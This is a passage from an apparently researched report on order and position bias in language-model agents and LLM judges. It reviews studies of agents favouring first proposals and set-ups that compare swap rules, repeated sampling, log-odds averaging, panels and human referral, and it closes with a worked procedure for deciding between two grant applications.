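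Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of list order by putting three identical businesses in the search results and varying only their positions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position at nearly equal rates. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose whichever business was listed third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

The order of arrival had a much stronger effect. Depending on the model and market, the first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, the least affected model, accepted the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the first proposal in all models, but for GPT-4.1 in that market it was 4.5-fold. These percentages may also come from only 15 choices, since 9 and 2 out of 15 would give 60% and 13.3%. With so few choices, a moderate preference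 for one place in the list could easily go unnoticed.

The first-proposal result may not be an order effect in the sense used so far. Bansal and colleagues think the agents accepted the first offer that was good enough. They conclude that the agents never waited to compare offers in the conditions where the first proposal won every time. An agent that pays as soon as an offer arrives is deciding whether to wait rather than choosing among three options, so its choice doesn't show how it would have ranked them.

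To separate the two explanations, researchers could hold back all three proposals and then show them together in random order. If the earliest proposal lost its advantage, the agents had been stopping too soon. If the agents still favored the first proposal on the page, they had an order effect as well. The proposals would also need to be identical. Bansal and colleagues specify that the businesses in the list test were identical but don't say so for the proposals.

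The order of businesses in search results can affect the order in which their replies arrive. If an agent contacts businesses from the top of the results down, the top business will often reply first. A model that favours the first reply could then favour businesses at the top of the list, even if it has no preference for list position.

This tendency can harm customers when the options are not close. In a separate experiment, Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100 and measured customers' total benefit, calculated as the value of suitable purchases minus their price. It fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers, though the longer lists may also have confused the models.

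The researchers know which businesses meet each customer's needs and at what price, which gives them a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the model's choices. They could test the near-tie account by using this measure to calculate how much better the best proposal was than the first, then checking whether agents rejected the first more often when the difference was large.

### Simulated choices and systems in use

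None of these studies observed a deployed system making real decisions. Rozado used synthetic CVs and job descriptions, though he cites several companies that already use language models to analyse CVs, including one that advertises "bias-free evaluations". Allouah and colleagues adapted real product listings for an invented shop, and Bansal and colleagues invented the businesses and customers.

A deployed system might make more or fewer close choices than a simulated one. A tool that screens every applicant would compare many unequal pairs, while a tool used only for finalists would compare mostly close ones. If the tool lists applicants in the order they applied, an order effect could systematically help those who applied early or late.

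Real shops often put popular or relevant products at the top, so an agent that favours the top row may sometimes be using a sensible clue. Allouah and colleagues removed that clue by randomising the positions, which is the right way to measure an order effect. In a real shop, how much this preference harmed a customer would depend on how well the shop ranks its products.

An operator could measure the order effect directly by randomising the order of options in a sample of real decisions and recording which option the system chose. To test whether the effect was strongest in close calls, the operator would also need ratings of the options from people who had not seen the system's choice.

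## Procedures for borderline comparisons

Some procedures can stop list order from deciding between two equally good applicants, though none can determine which is better. To compare the procedures, suppose a model favours applicant A over applicant B by d = 0.2 in log-odds, and being listed first adds b = 3 to an applicant's log-odds. Without the order effect, the model would choose A 55% of the time. With it, the log-odds of choosing A are 3.2 when A is listed first and −2.8 when A is listed second, so the model chooses A 96% of the time in one order and 6% in the other.

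| Procedure | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One random order, temperature 0 | 1 | whoever comes first wins |
| Both orders, temperature 0, disagreement counts as a tie | 2 | tie |
| Many answers at temperature 1, half in each order | about 2,100 | A wins 50.9%, barely detectable |
| Average of the two log-odds | 2 | d = 0.2 in favour of A |

All these figures assume a constant offset, meaning that first place helps A exactly as much as it helps B.

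### Random order

Choosing the order at random adds no work. Over many comparisons, every applicant has the same chance of coming first, so the order effect doesn't systematically help people who applied early or whose names start with A. But each result is still arbitrary because, as Yin and colleagues point out, a random order only randomises which option benefits.

That is often acceptable when a developer compares two systems over thousands of questions, because the errors largely cancel. It is much worse for a job applicant, who gets a random result that looks like an assessment. This can happen even when the choice isn't close. With b = 3, an applicant whom the model would choose 88% of the time without the order effect (d = 2) would still lose half the time at temperature 0.

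### Swapping and calling a disagreement a tie

A more cautious rule is to ask in both orders and accept a winner only if the two verdicts agree. In the example, the model picks A and then B, so the result is a tie. This prevents order alone from producing a winner.

The weakness of this rule is that the judge's offset determines what counts as a tie. With an offset of b = 3, even a preference of d = 2.9 produces a tie, although the model would choose the preferred option 95% of the time without the offset. If the offset were 0.1, A would win at d = 0.2.

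Soumik (2026) measured the effect of the rule in a comparison of bias mitigations. The paper has the same title, *Judging the Judges*, as the study by Shi's group. Five judges compared 400 pairs of answers from MT-bench, 24% of which had a human verdict of a tie. They also compared 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table gives agreement with the reference verdicts, and the last column shows how often the judge's result on MT-bench was a tie.

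| Judge | MT-bench, one order | MT-bench, swap rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swap rule | Ties, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 3%, 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 24%, 33% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 4%, 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 4%, 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 4%, 13% |

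The rule helped a little on MT-bench and hurt on LLMBar. The evidence for the gains was weak, since only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Three of the losses on LLMBar remained significant after the correction.

The scoring explains much of the contrast. A tie counted as correct only if the reference verdict was also a tie. This never happened on LLMBar, so every correct verdict that the rule turned into a tie became an error. The harm would be smaller if a tie led to another review instead of a final answer. The results suggest using the rule where real ties are common, but not where one option is known to be right.

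Judges can recognise identical answers and declare a tie, so testing them on identical answers provides little evidence about position bias when answers differ slightly. Soumik concludes from such a test that position bias is now negligible, because the judges almost never favoured the first answer. On the real pairs, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21% under the swap rule, so its verdict must have changed between orders in at least 17% of pairs. Chance explains some of these changes, but probably not many, since the temperature was 0.1.

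A better prompt reduced the number of disagreements. When Soumik combined the swap rule with a list of criteria and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's ties fell from 33% to 12%, and its agreement with people on MT-bench rose to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0%, the highest of any judge, at about $0.001 per comparison. On LLMBar, however, Claude did better with step-by-step reasoning alone (87.0%) than with the full combination (78.0%).

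### Sampling both orders repeatedly

When the two orders give opposite verdicts at temperature 0, averaging them gives A and B half a win each, which is a tie. Yin and colleagues warn that averaging often gives all options equal scores when the order effect is strong. This warning applies mainly at temperature 0, because their remedy, repeated sampling at a higher temperature, also averages over both orders.

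In the example, A would win 50.9% of the answers at temperature 1. To find how many answers are needed to detect this small lead, let p be the chance of choosing A in a given order. The variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.038 when A is first and 0.054 when A is second, an average of 0.046. With n answers, the standard error of A's share is the square root of 0.046/n. A's expected lead over an even split is 0.0091, which equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, when n is about 2,100.

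Even then, the test would detect the preference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 4,400 answers. A simpler test that pools the answers regardless of order would need about 11,700 just to reach the threshold, because it treats the effect of order as random noise.

The next table shows how many answers it takes for the expected lead to reach the threshold.

| Preference, d | Offset of 0.5 | Offset of 3 |
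|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 410 | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 350 |
| 1 | 15 | 92 |

Repeated sampling is practical for moderate preferences, but the closest calls and the most biased judges require many more answers. An operator should fix the number of answers in advance, because someone who keeps sampling until the result is significant will eventually find a preference between two identical options.

Yin and colleagues are right that temperature 0 hides small preferences, but raising the temperature helps only up to a point, because it weakens the preference as well as the order effect. In the example, the required number of answers falls from about 10,000 at temperature 0.5 to 2,100 at 1 and just under 2,000 at 1.25, then rises to 2,600 at 2.

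The share of wins may show how strong a preference is, with 80% indicating a stronger preference than 60%. But a larger order effect pulls the share towards 50%, so comparing two shares can be misleading unless the order effect is the same size in both comparisons. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders instead corrects for this, though it doesn't reduce the number of answers needed.

### Averaging log-odds

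If the developer makes token probabilities available, two queries can replace thousands. In the example, the log-odds of 3.2 and −2.8 average to 0.2, the correct value of d.

*BayesJudge* proves that this also works for judges that can declare a tie, because the probability of a tie cancels out when the other two verdicts are compared. (Its position terms are half the size of b. The −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the first section is therefore an offset of −4.7, and detecting d = 0.2 by sampling would take about 11,000 answers.)

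The method depends heavily on the offset being constant. If the true d is 0.2 and first place adds 3 to A but 3.6 to B, the log-odds of choosing A are 3.2 with A first and −3.4 with B first. These average to −0.1, so the method wrongly picks B. At d = 0.2, the two offsets have to match to within 0.4 for the method to pick the right winner. Fitch found that changing only the wording could move one model's offset by 0.7. That doesn't show that the offset differs between two options in the same prompt, but it is a reason to distrust a very small d. Repeating the two queries with several wordings is an easy check. If the sign of d changes with the wording, the user should treat the result as a tie.

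Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested a similar method in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They compared two ways of combining the results from the two orders. The first picks the most probable verdict in each order and then combines the verdicts, so opposite verdicts become a tie. The second averages the probabilities from both orders before picking a verdict. In the additive model, averaging probabilities gives the same winner as averaging log-odds but understates the margin.

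The judges wrote a short explanation and then chose between A, B and a tie. The table shows their accuracy, with half a point for a tie.

| Judge and test | Verdict first, then combine | Average first, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 56.7% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-bench | 57.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o, MT-bench | 86.1% | 86.5% |

The two methods give the same result when the verdicts agree, so Llama's large gain comes from pairs on which the verdicts disagreed. The probabilities must have favored the better answer on well over half of those pairs. This is good evidence that Llama had a real preference on many of the pairs where its verdict flipped. The finding may not hold for the closest choices, because every pair had a clear winner. RewardBench has known right answers, and Wang and colleagues used only the MT-bench pairs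 on which the human raters were unanimous.

For a borderline choice, reporting the average, such as "51% for A", is more useful than just naming A the winner. For Llama on RewardBench, naming a winner after averaging raised the mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes, from 0.240 to 0.265. Reporting the average instead kept the accuracy at 73.2% and lowered the error to 0.222.

Written reasoning makes token probabilities less informative. After an explanation, GPT-4o's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, because the explanation had already determined the verdict. Leaving out the explanation spread the probabilities out and led to fewer extreme differences between the two orders. Without it, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but fell from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-bench, in a version without the tie option. Llama became less accurate on both. A user of a small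 model may therefore have to choose between better verdicts and more informative probabilities.

### Scoring each option separately

The order of the options can't influence a judge that scores each one in its own prompt. Comparing two options this way takes only two queries. But the order of the information about each applicant can still affect the score, as Hämäläinen found with identical traits. Close options also often get the same score.

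Wang and colleagues had models score pairs of answers from RewardBench on a nine-point scale. The most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can break these ties. For example, if a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives the other 55% and 45%, the most probable score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.40 and 7.45. Among the tied pairs, the averages identified the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

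A finer scale does not necessarily reduce ties. With 99 points instead of nine, GPT-4o's ties rose slightly, from 17% to 20%. One likely reason is that models tend to choose round numbers. In a related test, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five about 18 times the probability of the numbers next to it.

Whether separate scoring is better than direct comparison depends on the judge. GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared the answers directly (90.5% against 88.0% on RewardBench), while Llama did better with separate scores (79.3% against 74.2%). Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts at once takes a more capable model.

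### Panels of models

Using several models as judges doesn't remove an order effect if they all receive the options in the same order. Suppose two judges have an offset of 3 and a third has an offset of −3, and all three have d = 0.2. At temperature 0, A wins by two votes to one when A is first, and B wins by two to one when B is first. Each judge has to receive both orders, so a panel of three takes six queries.

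Taking a majority vote over repeated answers from one model in one order is even worse, because it makes the result look more reliable by strengthening the order effect. In the running example, the model chooses A 96% of the time when A is first, and a majority of three such answers favours A 99.6% of the time.

A panel can show how much the preference depends on the judge. If the estimates of d from three models are 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1, the user has little reason to follow any of them. Of the earlier studies that Soumik reviews, one found that diverse panels improve reliability, and another found that adding more perspectives can amplify some biases.

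The choice of panel members also matters. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on nine systems (36 pairs). Two judges ordered about 2 pairs differently from the human ranking, two about 6, and one about 15. The low-cost models Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with the human votes more closely than Opus and Sonnet did, so price is a poor guide to choosing panel members. The study tested the judges one at a time and doesn't show how well they would perform as a panel.

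### Referral to a person

Yin and colleagues propose using the order effect as a signal of the options' quality. A strong preference for the first option would suggest that both are good, and a strong preference for the second would suggest that both are weak. A strong effect in either direction could also trigger further evaluation or human review.

The direction of the order effect is a poor guide to the quality of the options because models switch from favouring the first to favouring the second at different quality levels. With résumés from the second-best tier, Llama 3 8B favoured the first and GPT-4o-mini the second. If favouring the first is taken to mean that the options are strong, and favouring the second that they are weak, the same tier counts as strong for one model and weak for the other. Some models in Labruna's experiment also favoured the first of two irrelevant answers,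 which would then count as good. A user who wants to know whether both options are weak can ask for a separate assessment of each.

Sending cases for review when the two orders produce different verdicts is better, because it doesn't depend on the direction of the order effect, but it could still send many cases to people. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of judges on chatbot answers that contain advertising, swapping the answers changed an average of 31% of verdicts across eight judges, and 24% for the best judge. At the average rate, 1,000 verdicts would produce about 314 reviews, or more than 50 hours of work at ten minutes each.

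The trigger also misses some cases that need review. A judge with a very small offset won't change its verdict at d = 0.2, however close the applicants are. And a verdict that stays the same after the swap may rest on something irrelevant, such as Claude 3 Haiku's preference for certain names.

Alternatively, the judge can abstain when it is unsure. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) did this with a guarantee about how often the remaining verdicts would agree with people. They asked a judge the same question several times, each with different examples of human judgments, and used the average probability of the winning answer as the judge's confidence. They then used about 500 human verdicts to set the confidence threshold, starting with the strictest and lowering it until the upper bound on disagreement reached the limit. If a cheap model fell below its threshold, the question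 went to a stronger one, and the system abstained if no model was confident enough.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, the system judged 63% of the pairs and abstained on the rest. It met a target of 85% agreement with people in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time and never met the target. People agreed with one another less on the pairs the system abstained on (82%, against 90% on the rest), so the system abstained on choices that people also find harder.

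The guarantee covers the average over all accepted verdicts, not each one. An order effect can also let contradictory verdicts pass a confidence threshold. In the running example, the model is 96% confident in A when A is first and 94% confident in B when B is first, so both verdicts would pass a 90% threshold. The operator has to combine the two orders before applying the threshold, which lowers the confidence to 50.9%. More generally, Jung and colleagues found that a judge's raw probability overstates its agreement with people, even for GPT-4.

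*BayesJudge* estimates uncertainty by combining human votes with swapped model verdicts. Among 1,000 pairs of summaries, human disagreement was about twice as high in the least certain fifth as in the most certain fifth. Part of this link is built in because the estimate uses the human votes. The researchers have not tested the estimate as a way to decide which cases people should review.

Sometimes a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system for factual questions in which an unsure judge searches the web, judges again, and refers the case to a person only if it is still unsure. This would help compare two applicants if one claimed a qualification that the employer could check, but not if the facts were complete and the applicants were equally good.

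### Deciding one remaining grant

Suppose a research funder has two applications left, A and B, and money to fund only one. Its model has the same preference and offset as the one in the running example, but the funder cannot access token probabilities. The funder could proceed as follows.

1. **Check each application alone against the minimum standard.** A forced choice names a winner even if both applications should fail. If only one passes, it gets the grant. If neither does, the funder keeps the money. Here, both pass.
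2. **Fix the rules before comparing.** The funder settles the prompt, the number of answers and the smallest preference worth acting on. It chooses d = 1, at which the model would pick the better application 73% of the time without an offset.
3. **Ask in both orders.** With the applicants' names removed, the funder collects 100 answers in each order at temperature 1. The model chooses A 96 times when A is first and 6 times when A is second. The average of the log-odds is 0.2, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.9. A second wording gives a similar result.
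4. **Compare the interval with the threshold.** The whole interval lies between −1 and 1, so the funder treats the choice as a close call. If the whole interval had been above 1, the funder would have treated A as the model's recommendation and asked a reviewer to check the reasons. If it had included 1, the funder would have referred the case to reviewers without a recommendation.
5. **Ask two reviewers.** They read the applications in opposite orders and don't see the model's answers. If both prefer the same application for a reason in the published criteria, it wins. If a missing fact could settle the matter, the funder asks the applicants for it.
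6. **If the reviewers find no relevant difference, declare a tie.** The funder splits the grant if half the money would still be useful to each project. Otherwise, it draws lots.

The 200 answers in step 3 are enough to show that any preference between the applications is probably too small to matter, which is all the funder needs to know. Finding out which application the model prefers would take about 2,100 answers.

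A lottery makes sense when both options meet the standard, only one can win, and further review would take more effort than the likely benefit justifies. It gives each applicant the same chance as randomizing the order of the options at temperature 0, but the funder uses it only after people have looked for a difference, and can tell the applicants how it made the decision. The odds should be equal, because giving A a 55% chance when d is 0.2 would bring back a preference that the funder had already decided was too small to act on. If nobody has to win, as when a developer compares two chatbots, the developer can record a tie instead.
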